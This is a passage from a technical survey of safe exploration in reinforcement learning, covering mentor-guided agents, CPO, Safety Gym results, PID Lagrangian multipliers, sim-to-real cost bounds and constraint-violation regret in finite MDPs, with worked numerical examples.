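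The number of questions rises quickly with the number of dimensions in the state. By the same rough calculation, an agent taking a million steps would ask questions on 10% of them in two dimensions, 53% in ten and 93% in a hundred. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions. They expect an initial set of recorded data to help, because the agent would no longer need to cover the whole space with questions.

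Their 2024 paper considered only survival. The 2025 paper proves that an agent can also earn a high reward when its actions have irreversible effects. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and makes a separate run, so an agent that ends in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven gets no credit for doing as well as possible there. As the run gets longer, both the average shortfall in reward and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero. The agent needs no resets and no prior experience of the environment.

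The agent needs a perfect measure of the distance between states, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem. The agent must also observe the full state and know the class of rules that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires a lot of computation.

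Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, which does not need a measure of distance. It explores only by letting a mentor act in its place, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. This holds in any computable environment, but the ideal agent has to maintain beliefs about all such environments, so in practice one can only approximate it. In a simple test environment with a weak mentor, an approximation outperformed its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

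Cohen and colleagues also consider letting the agent explore for itself while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions. They prefer this approach if the mentor can reliably recognise danger. In complex environments, though, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. Such a mentor is a good example for the agent to follow, but would be bad at judging which of the agent's own plans to veto.

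A mentor can spare the robot its 299 trials only if the mentor already knows about the ramp from experience, inspection or calculation. If the mentor always takes the path because nobody has ever tested the ramp, the robot learns to do the same, and the ramp's risk remains unknown. The robot also learns to use a ramp with a 2% risk if the mentor uses it. The guarantees in both papers by Plaut and colleagues are relative to the mentor, so they can hold even though this mentor exceeds the operator's limit. For high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues want a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest that it may be better not to deploy the system if no such mentor exists.

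## Simulated robots trained under a cost limit

Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to represent the policy, and one training run may last 10,000 episodes or more. Researchers usually train robots this way in simulators, because a simulated robot can fall off the ramp 299 times without damaging anything. Since 2017 they have used simulated robots to test whether such learners can keep their cost within a limit, both during training and at the end of it.

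The algorithms in these tests limit an expected cost. The cost is usually 1 for each time step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a forbidden area. A limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode therefore allows 25 unsafe steps on average.

### Small steps with a predicted cost

A learner cannot measure a new policy's cost without running it, but it can predict that cost from episodes it has already run if the new policy is nearly the same as the current one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in an algorithm now known as CPO. The paper presents CPO as the first general-purpose method with guarantees of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", meaning for every policy used during training.

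The prediction relies on the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ once, compared with following the current policy throughout. If the current policy $\pi_k$ has cost $J_C(\pi_k)$, the predicted cost of a new policy $\pi$ is

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

The prediction uses actions from the new policy but states from the current policy's episodes. It is slightly wrong because a robot that acts differently also reaches different states.

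Each update of CPO works as follows.

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy. Estimate its cost and how reward and cost would change with the network's parameters.
2. Consider only policies close to the current one. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, may be at most $\delta$. This set is the trust region.
3. Treat reward and cost as linear within the region, and find the change that raises the reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.
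4. If no policy in the region meets the predicted limit, ignore the reward and take the largest permitted step in the direction that lowers the cost. This is the recovery step.
5. Check the proposed policy against the sampled prediction, without the linear approximation, and shorten the step if it fails.

Suppose a delivery robot's policy has a single parameter, its speed, and the cost limit is 25. The current cost is 23 and rises by 1 for each additional 0.1 metres per second. The trust region allows the speed to change by up to 0.3. Driving faster earns more reward, so CPO raises the speed by 0.2, which brings the predicted cost to 25. If the current cost were 27, CPO would lower the speed by 0.2. If it were 30, even the largest allowed reduction would only bring the predicted cost down to 27, so CPO would take the recovery step and lower the speed by 0.3.

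### How far one update can exceed the limit

Achiam and colleagues prove that if the learner solves the update exactly, without sampling errors or linear approximations, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The new policy's actions have an average cost advantage in each state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value of that average over all states.

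The trust region limits the change in action probabilities to at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ on average over states, or about 7 percentage points for $\delta = 0.01$. Small differences in action lead the robot to different states, and this effect can build up over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The resulting errors in cost add up over about as many steps, which is why the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears squared.

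With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted excess is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Achiam and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments, which gives about $5{,}600\,\epsilon$. Their cost limits range from 0.1 to 10.

Even a small $\epsilon$ can make the bound useless. Suppose that in one state a risky action has an expected cost one unit higher than the alternative, and the new policy takes it 5 percentage points more often. Then $\epsilon$ is at least 0.05, and the bound with $\gamma = 0.995$ allows an excess of 280. That is more than the largest discounted cost any policy can have if the cost is at most 1 per step, which is $1/(1-\gamma) = 200$.

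A smaller trust region would tighten the bound but slow down learning. To reduce the excess in this example to 1, $\delta$ would have to be about 280 times smaller if $\epsilon$ shrank in proportion to the change in the policy, or about 80,000 times smaller if $\epsilon$ stayed at 0.05. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would never exceed the limit, because it leaves room for the worst case at every step. They expect its steps to be too small in practice when $\gamma$ is close to 1. CPO takes larger steps but lacks that guarantee.

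The theorem also assumes the current policy's cost is known. With 30 episodes per batch and a standard deviation of 20 between episodes, the estimated cost has a standard error of about 3.7. A policy with a true cost of 28 would appear to meet a limit of 25 in about one batch out of five. The check in step 5 doesn't catch this error, because it uses the same samples.

CPO's guarantee also requires the starting policy to be within the limit, and a network with random parameters may not be. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a cost of 60, and each recovery step lowers it by 3. The learner then runs 12 policies above the limit of 25 before it reaches a permitted one, which takes 360 episodes at 30 per policy. The guarantee does not bound the length of this phase.

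In practice CPO did much better than its bound guaranteed. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrow strip, and in another it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit through most of training. A method with a Lagrange multiplier usually ended within the limit but exceeded it earlier in training. With that method, the ant's cost was roughly acceptable until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

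Achiam and colleagues made the cost stricter by adding a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, and most of their published curves show this stricter cost instead of the true one. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO came close to the limit even without this safety margin.

### Safety Gym

Two years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a harder set of simulated tasks that became a standard test. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Safety Gym* (November 2019), that real-world uses would need algorithms that are "safe even while learning".

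Safety Gym has three robots: a point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. In each task, a robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. The surroundings contain forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode. The three robots, three kinds of task and two levels of difficulty combine to make 18 tasks with a cost limit.

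Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They trained the point and the car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo for ten times as long. They compared CPO with two widely used algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks as a fraction of the result for PPO without a cost limit.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Average cost over all of training |
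|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO, which has a theorem about every update, ended with 59% of the excess cost of a learner that ignored costs. The multiplier methods removed nearly all the excess, but also most of the return. Ray and colleagues concluded that approximation errors prevented CPO from meeting the limit on almost all the tasks, and that these tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They had also left out the learned safety margin that Achiam and colleagues used.

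A robot can keep its cost low without learning to do its task. On the Doggo tasks, PPO with a multiplier nearly met the limit but had an average return of zero. CPO achieved about half the return of PPO without the multiplier, and its excess cost was slightly higher. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and ran each task with only three random seeds, so these results apply to particular 2019 implementations and do not settle which approach is better.

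The last column uses their measure of safety during training, the cost rate, which is the total cost of all training episodes divided by the total number of steps. At a rate of 0.025, the average training episode has a cost of 25, which is the limit. Even at this rate, a training run contains 250,000 unsafe steps for the point robot and 2.5 million for Doggo.

### Why the multiplier reacts late

The multiplier methods ended near the limit, but their cost often passed it several times during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found overshoot or oscillation in most Safety Gym tasks and traced it to the rule that adjusts the multiplier:

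$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

Here $K_I$ is a step size. Apart from the floor at zero, the multiplier is a running total of past excess cost. It starts to rise only after the learner has measured a violation, and it keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. By then it may be high enough to push the cost far below the limit, and it takes time to fall again. Engineers call this kind of update integral control and have long known that it tends to oscillate.

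A simple model shows how this happens. Let $e$ be the excess cost. Learning to earn more reward raises $e$ at a rate $u$, and the multiplier lowers it at a rate $b\lambda$. In continuous time,

$$\dot e = u - b\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = K_I\, e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot e = -\,b K_I\, e.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. If the cost starts at the limit with $\lambda = 0$, it oscillates around the limit forever with amplitude $u/\sqrt{bK_I}$. In real training, the curvature of the reward and cost functions can damp the oscillations, so they often die down.

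A larger $K_I$ makes the swings smaller and faster. Stooke and colleagues observed this too, but with a very large $K_I$ the multiplier jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the robots earned less reward. They therefore added two terms to the rule:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,(J_C-d) + K_I\, I + K_D\,(J_C - J_{C,\text{prev}})_+\big).$$

$I$ is the running total, again kept at or above zero. The proportional term, with strength $K_P$, responds to the current excess, and in the model above it acts as friction. The derivative term, with strength $K_D$, responds to a rise in cost since the last update, even if the cost is within the limit. It is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows an improvement. Together with the integral term, these two terms form a PID controller, one of the most common designs in engineering.

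Suppose the limit is 25, and the cost rises from 15 to 45 and then falls. This example uses the same costs for all three versions so that they can be compared, although in training each multiplier would change the costs. With $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_P = K_D = 0.02$, the versions respond as follows.

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
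| Multiplier, integral only | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| With proportional term | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| With proportional and derivative terms | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The ordinary multiplier peaks after the cost has started to fall, and at update 7 it is still 0.3 although the cost is well below the limit. With the proportional term, the multiplier rises and falls with the cost. The derivative term makes it rise at update 2, before any violation.

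On a Doggo task with a cost limit of 200, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations while the return stayed high. The derivative term removed the initial overshoot and made the cost approach its limit more slowly, which would give a person supervising the robot more time to react. Across four tasks, the proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of $K_I$ values.

The right size of the multiplier also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is made ten times larger, the multiplier must also be ten times larger to have the same effect. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the sizes of the reward and cost gradients at each update. With this correction, learning on one task was almost the same whether they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

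PID control does not guarantee that the cost stays within the limit during learning, because the controller responds to costs already measured and its derivative term only extrapolates their recent trend. The improvement may also depend on the implementation. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

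### Different ways to count violations during training

The costs in the table above average exactly 25 over the eight updates. By Ray and colleagues' measure, this training run meets the limit, because the cheap episodes at the beginning and end make up for the expensive ones in the middle. Stooke and colleagues instead add up only the amounts above the limit,

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\big),$$

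which gives $10 + 20 + 10 = 40$. This is a form of violation regret, counted per update instead of per episode.

Ray and colleagues knew that a run with large swings could have the same cost rate as a steady one, and they considered the steady run clearly better. They still chose the cost rate because it counts every unsafe event, including those within the limit, and equal totals usually mean equal harm. This choice makes sense if the cost is wear on a machine. But if the limit is the most risk an operator will accept in any episode, unusually safe episodes cannot compensate for dangerous ones, and the sum of excesses is the better measure.

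Many comparisons use neither measure. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that much benchmark work considers only the return and cost of the final policy. Benchmarks such as *GUARD* (2023), which builds on Safety Gym's tasks and code, make these comparisons more uniform. However, comparing final policies cannot show how often an algorithm broke the limit during training.

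Averages also don't show the worst episodes, as with the delivery robots in the opening example. *Saute RL* reports the distribution of costs during training on a Safety Gym task in which a car drives to goals.

| Algorithm | Mean cost | Cost not exceeded in 90% of episodes | Cost not exceeded in 99% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
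| PID-controlled multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID-controlled multiplier lowered the mean cost by almost a third compared with no constraint, but its highest-cost episodes had higher costs than those without a constraint. Sauté, the method the paper proposes, adds the remaining cost budget to the robot's state, so the policy can shift to safer actions as the budget runs out. At most 1% of its episodes had any cost. Since the mean was 0.22, those episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22, so even this method did not prevent all costly episodes during training.

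In 2026, Tangri and Calliess still built on CPO's local update. Wendl, As and colleagues wrote in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that methods which scale to complex tasks "typically fail to ensure safety during learning", while methods with guarantees often struggle to scale.

### If all the failures are simulated

A guarantee during learning is arguably unnecessary in a simulator, because the user only needs a safe policy at the end, and a learner that can fail freely is likely to find a better one. Ray and colleagues note that ordinary learners without a stored record of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Limiting those events in a simulator would slow learning without preventing any real harm.

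Simulated experience is also quick to collect. In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues could train a robot for 200 million steps in less than an hour on a single graphics card. That is 200,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, which would include about 200 examples of a failure that happens once in a thousand episodes. At the same speed, an engineer could run the 298,000 clean ramp crossings from the earlier calculation in about an hour and a half, if each took 1,000 steps.

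Oscillation does little harm in this setting. The engineer can save the policy at many points during training, choose one whose cost is below the limit, and test it on new episodes. If none passes, the engineer has lost only computing time. CPO's loose bound also matters little here, because the engineer can measure the final policy's cost in a separate test instead of deducing it.

Ray and colleagues accepted that unsafe exploration is usually not a concern in a simulator. They cared about it because they expected more training to happen in the real world, particularly for systems that interact with people, who are hard to simulate. Six years later, As and colleagues still described simulators as key to many of the field's successes.

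For robots trained in simulation, the argument depends on whether the simulator predicts the real cost. As with the Mars landing, simulated tests cannot reveal errors in the simulator's own model, such as a simulated floor that is less slippery than the real one.

### From the simulator to a real robot

The most common way to prepare for such errors is domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many simulators with different physical properties, such as friction or mass, in the hope that some of them resemble the real world. However, if the designer limits the average cost over all the simulators, a policy can meet the limit on average but exceed it in the few simulators most like the real world.

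As and colleagues derive a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

$$C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D.$$

Here $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost over the simulators, and $\bar D$ is the average distance between a simulator's distribution of next states and the real one. $L_C$ is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states.

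Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, moving the robot by one metre changes the future cost by at most 10, and the simulators misplace the robot by an average of 1 centimetre per step. The real cost can then exceed the simulated cost by up to $99 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 9.9$. To be sure of keeping the real cost within a limit of 25, the engineer would have to keep the simulated cost below about 15. With an average error of 3 centimetres, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by almost 30, so the engineer could not be sure that even a policy with no simulated cost would meet the limit.

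The SPiDR method turns this bound into a change to the training cost. At each step, the learner calculates the next state in several simulators with different properties and measures the variance of the results. It adds this variance, multiplied by a fixed weight $\lambda$ (not a Lagrange multiplier), to the cost, then trains with any algorithm for constrained problems. The policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators' results differ widely, such as a sharp turn at high speed, even if each simulator gives a low cost.

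The SPiDR paper tested policies on a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with five real trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real robots, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. The results on the Go1 were similar when PPO with a Lagrangian method replaced the original learning algorithm. The failure of domain randomisation counts against the simple defence of simulated training, because those policies had met the limit in simulation.

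Caution did not always reduce performance. The car performed better with SPiDR than with ordinary domain randomisation, which often made it overshoot its target. When trained with an earlier robust method at its default settings, the Go1 followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. With SPiDR, it completed all ten trials without falling. By the same calculation as for the ramp, a policy with that record could still have a risk of falling as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

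As and colleagues also trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another with different dynamics. Policies trained in a single simulator or with ordinary domain randomisation exceeded the cost limit on all six tasks, while those trained with SPiDR met it on all six. These results include only costs in the test simulator, not those that arose in the training simulator.

A theorem by As and colleagues states that the final policy will meet the limit in the real world, even though it has never run there. For this to hold, the added cost must be at least as large as the effect of the worst difference between the simulators and reality. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate this difference without real data, so they use disagreement between simulators as a substitute. They prove that the substitute is large enough if the mismatch is bounded and $\lambda$ is suitable.

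Disagreement between the simulators can be a poor guide when they all share the same mistake. If none of them models a loose wheel, their predictions of how the car takes a corner will agree, and the added cost will be close to zero even though the car is in danger. The engineer's inspection of the ramp had the same weakness. Checking for such mistakes requires trials on the real robot, and in these experiments the trials with domain randomisation exceeded the cost limit on real machines.

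### Learning after deployment

Even a robot trained in a good simulator has something left to learn in the real world, and if it keeps learning there, it needs a safety guarantee that holds while it learns. As and colleagues suggest training policies in simulation and then using safe exploration. Wendl and colleagues, a group that includes three of the same researchers, developed a method that does this.

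The robot starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from earlier data. Before it takes an action chosen by the policy being trained, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it took that action and then switched to the cautious policy. It takes the action only if the total is below the limit, and otherwise follows the cautious policy. For example, if the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10 and the estimate is 12, the total is 22, ignoring discounting, so the robot takes the action. If the cost so far were 14, the total would be 26, and the robot would follow the cautious policy.

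CPO predicts the average cost of a whole policy before running it, whereas this method checks each action during the episode and can always switch to a cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every learning episode meets the limit on expected cost. They assume that the real dynamics are smooth, with known constants, and that the cautious policy meets the limit under every plausible model of them. If the starting policy comes from a simulator, the designer must also supply a bound on how much the simulator differs from the real world. If that bound is too small, the cautious policy may be unsafe and the robot may switch to it too late.

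## Finite problems in which violations are counted from the first episode

Wendl and colleagues' guarantee covers every learning episode but assumes smooth dynamics with known constants. A learner does not need that assumption if the problem has finitely many states and actions, because it can count how often each action in each state led to each next state. Since 2020, researchers have proved bounds for such problems on the total amount by which the policies run during learning exceed a cost limit, counting from the first episode.

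### The problem as a linear program

Suppose first that the model is known. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard solution, which they credit to Altman's 1999 book. It searches over visit frequencies instead of policies. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that, at step $h$ of an episode, the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The expected reward and the expected cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the whole problem becomes a linear program:

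$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a) \le d,$$
$$\sum_a q_1(s,a) = \mu(s), \qquad \sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a') \;\text{ for } h \ge 2, \qquad q \ge 0.$$

Here $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the starting states and $p$ the transition probabilities. The equations in the second line require the agent to be in a state at step $h$ exactly as often as it arrives there from step $h-1$. The policy recovered from $q$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $q_h(s,a)/\sum_b q_h(s,b)$.

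For example, the delivery robot's courtyard might be dry on 80% of days and wet on 20%. The robot earns 1 for taking the ramp and 0.4 for taking the path. The ramp's risk is 0.005 on dry days and 0.05 on wet days, and the limit is 0.01. Using the ramp on every dry day takes up $0.8 \times 0.005 = 0.004$ of the limit. The remaining 0.006 allows a frequency of $0.006/0.05 = 0.12$ for "wet, ramp", so the robot uses the ramp on $0.12/0.2 = 60\%$ of wet days.

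Ordinary dynamic programming cannot find this policy, because it chooses the best action in each state separately, but the right choice on a wet day depends on how much risk the robot takes on dry days. If the risk on a dry day were 0.0125, dry days alone would reach the limit, and the robot should never use the ramp on wet days.

### Two ways to add up violations

A learner that does not know the model will sometimes run policies that exceed the limit. Efroni and colleagues measure this in two ways. The excess total is the sum of excesses that Stooke and colleagues used for simulated robots, here counted over $K$ episodes. The signed total also subtracts the amounts by which policies stay below the limit. With $J_c(\pi_k)$ for the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$, it is

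$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the learner alternates between a policy with no risk and one with a risk of 0.02. After 1,000 episodes the signed total is 0, because the risk-free episodes cancel the violations. The excess total is $500 \times 0.01 = 5$. A bound on the excess total therefore also bounds the signed total, but a bound on the signed total does not bound the excess total.

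In most of the theory, the goal is to keep the total excess growing more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, usually like $\sqrt K$. If the total were exactly $\sqrt K$, it would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The average excess per episode would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total would grow tenfold. Such a bound therefore shows that violations become smaller or rarer, but not that they stop, and it does not limit the risk of any particular episode.

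### A learner that gives untested actions the benefit of the doubt

OptCMDP has the stronger guarantee of the algorithms in Efroni and colleagues' paper. It requires only that some policy meets the limit, and the learner need not know which one.

1. Estimate every reward, cost and transition probability from the counts, with a confidence interval around each. The intervals narrow roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ observations.
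2. Take the most favourable reward and the lowest cost within each interval.
3. Among all transition probabilities within their intervals, and all policies, find the pair with the highest expected reward that appears to meet the limit.
4. Run that policy for one episode and update the counts.

A larger linear program solves step 3. Its variables are the frequencies of each combination of state, action and next state.

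The proof relies on the true model always lying within the intervals, which happens with high probability. The best permitted policy then always appears permitted, so the learner never predicts less reward than that policy would earn. Any shortfall in reward or excess in cost comes from the gap between the learner's favourable assumptions and the truth, and the widths of the intervals for the actions it takes limit this gap. These widths shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ tries of an action. Since $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt n$ is about $2\sqrt n$, the total shortfall and the total excess each grow at most like $\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithms.

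This learner has to break the limit to learn. Suppose the courtyard is always wet, so that the ramp's risk is 5%. The learner's initial estimate of that risk is zero, so it uses the ramp in every episode. It needs about 940 crossings before even its favourable estimate of the risk exceeds the 1% limit, according to a rough calculation with the kind of interval that OptCMDP uses for costs, at 95% confidence. By then the robot has fallen about 47 times.

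After that the learner mixes the ramp with the path, but it still uses the ramp too often. Once it has used the ramp 10,000 times, its favourable estimate of the ramp's risk is about 3.8%. It therefore uses the ramp in 26% of episodes, while the best permitted share is 20%, and its true risk is 1.3% per episode.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, restate OptCMDP's bound on the excess total as

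$$H^2\sqrt{S^3 A K},$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, again without constants and logarithms. Such bounds are very loose for early episodes. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, use a small media-streaming task in their experiments. A device stores up to 20 packets, and at each of ten steps it chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which does so with probability 0.1. It should avoid running out of packets, but may use the fast service in only five steps per episode on average. The worst possible policy exceeds this limit by 5. With 21 states and two actions, the formula only improves on the trivial bound of $5K$ after about 7 million episodes.

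### Multipliers and cancelled errors

Solving a linear program in every episode takes a lot of computation when there are many states, so Efroni and colleagues also analyse two algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier and need only ordinary dynamic programming, as in the Mars landing. One of them, OptDual-CMDP, finds the best policy for the current multiplier under favourable estimates, then adjusts the multiplier based on that policy's estimated cost. Both algorithms require that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, though the learner need not know that policy. Their totals also grow like $\sqrt K$, but Efroni and colleagues could prove this only for the signed total.

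In the courtyard with dry and wet days, the ramp earns 0.6 more than the path on a wet day and adds 0.05 of risk, so the two tie at a multiplier of 12. Just above 12, the robot never uses the ramp on wet days, and its risk is 0.004. Just below 12, it always uses the ramp on wet days, and its risk rises to 0.014. A learner whose multiplier hovers around 12 can run the riskier policy in 60% of episodes and the safer one in the rest. Its average risk is then exactly 0.01 and the signed total stays near zero, but the excess total grows by 2.4 every 1,000 episodes.

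In theory, such updates bring the average over all episodes close to the best permitted solution. A user who wants a final policy can therefore pick one of the past policies at random, and its expected cost, averaged over the draw, will be close to the limit or below it. This does not guarantee that each policy used during learning is close to the limit. Efroni and colleagues believe that the weaker guarantee is not an artefact of their analysis, and they left open whether a multiplier method could do better. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that the oscillation of these methods keeps individual policies from being even nearly permitted. The same oscillation appears in simulated robots.

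Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) gave the first positive answer in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. Their algorithm uses a multiplier and an estimated model, and its totals grow more slowly than $K$ without any cancellation. The main step is a proof that, for a regularised version of the updates, the latest policy converges, not just the average of all policies so far. They extend this proof to problems with several constraints.

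Regularisation in general adds a mild pull away from extreme values, and the spring model of the multiplier suggests why it can help. In that model the excess cost $e$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ drive each other in an endless oscillation. Adding a pull of strength $\tau$ on the multiplier towards zero gives

$$\dot e = u - b\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = K_I\,e - \tau\lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot e + \tau\,\dot e + bK_I\,e = \tau u.$$

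The new term $\tau\dot e$ damps the oscillation. With $u = b = K_I = 1$ and $\tau = 0.2$, each swing is about half the size of the one before. But the cost now settles above the limit, by $\tau u/(bK_I) = 0.2$. A stronger pull therefore ends the oscillation sooner but leaves a larger permanent violation. To make the average violation approach zero, a learner has to weaken the pull over time or use a weaker pull when it plans a longer run.

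Müller and colleagues' result does not let violations cancel out in the total, but a total that grows more slowly than $K$ may still grow forever. The result is therefore not enough for an operator who cannot accept any violations.

### Starting from a known safe policy

Liu and colleagues' first algorithm, OptPess-LP, keeps the excess total at zero with high probability if the learner starts with a policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit $d$. It uses optimistic estimates of rewards, as OptCMDP does, but pessimistic estimates of costs.

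It first runs the known safe policy until even a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost is below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$. In the streaming task, with a safe policy that uses the fast service once per episode, the midpoint is 3. After that, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. Policies that differ only slightly from the safe one qualify first. They occasionally visit new states and actions, which narrows the intervals there and lets more policies qualify.

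On the ramp with a 5% risk, a pessimistic learner would estimate the risk at about 6.2% after 10,000 crossings. It would use the ramp in 16% of episodes, so its true risk would be 0.8% per episode, compared with 1.3% for the optimistic learner with the same data. As the learners collect more data, the share of episodes in which they use the ramp approaches 20%, from below for the pessimistic learner and from above for the optimistic one.

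Pessimism slows learning because it makes the actions the learner knows least about look the most unsafe. Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, which Liu and colleagues had not tested, and found its performance "singularly bad", with the algorithm choosing the safe policy for very long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds a second form of optimism. Besides giving a bonus to rarely tried actions, it chooses the most favourable transition probabilities within their intervals, as OptCMDP does.

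Optimism about the transitions could make a dangerous policy look safe, so DOPE's penalty on cost has to cover that error as well. Suppose the cost limit is 3 and a policy has an estimated cost of 2.4 under the favourable transitions. The penalty adds 0.2 for uncertainty about the costs and 0.4 for uncertainty about the transitions, which brings the total to 3, so the policy just qualifies. If the intervals contain the true values, the policy's cost under the favourable transitions is at most 2.6. Bura and colleagues prove that switching to the true transitions can add at most the same 0.4, so the true cost is at most 3.

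Their bound on the reward lost during learning is

$$\frac{S H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{AK},$$

which is smaller than Liu and colleagues' bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$. The improvement in the opening phase is larger. For the streaming task, without constants and logarithms, Liu and colleagues' formula allows about 46 million episodes with the safe policy, and DOPE's phase lasts about 550,000.

In the experiments, which were averaged over 20 runs, OptCMDP earned the most reward but violated the limit substantially. DOPE and OptPess-LP had no violations, and DOPE began to learn much sooner. Starting from a less cautious safe policy helped DOPE a little. Bura and colleagues computed these safe policies by solving the true problem with a limit one fifth as large, which an operator facing an unknown system could not do.

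Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that knows how low a cost some policy achieves, but not which policy. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, uses a multiplier and tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time. The total violation stays below a constant however long the learner runs. This total is signed, so later episodes with costs below the limit can offset the violations at the beginning. The constant can also be very large. For the streaming task, the part of the formula that counts the early episodes exceeds 10 million.

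| Algorithm | What the learner needs | Which total the bound covers | Growth over $K$ episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | some policy meets the limit | excess | $\sqrt K$ |
| OptDual-CMDP | some policy meets it with room to spare | signed | $\sqrt K$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost of a strictly safe policy | signed | constant |
| OptPess-LP, DOPE | a strictly safe policy and its cost | excess | zero |

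### Why the margin matters

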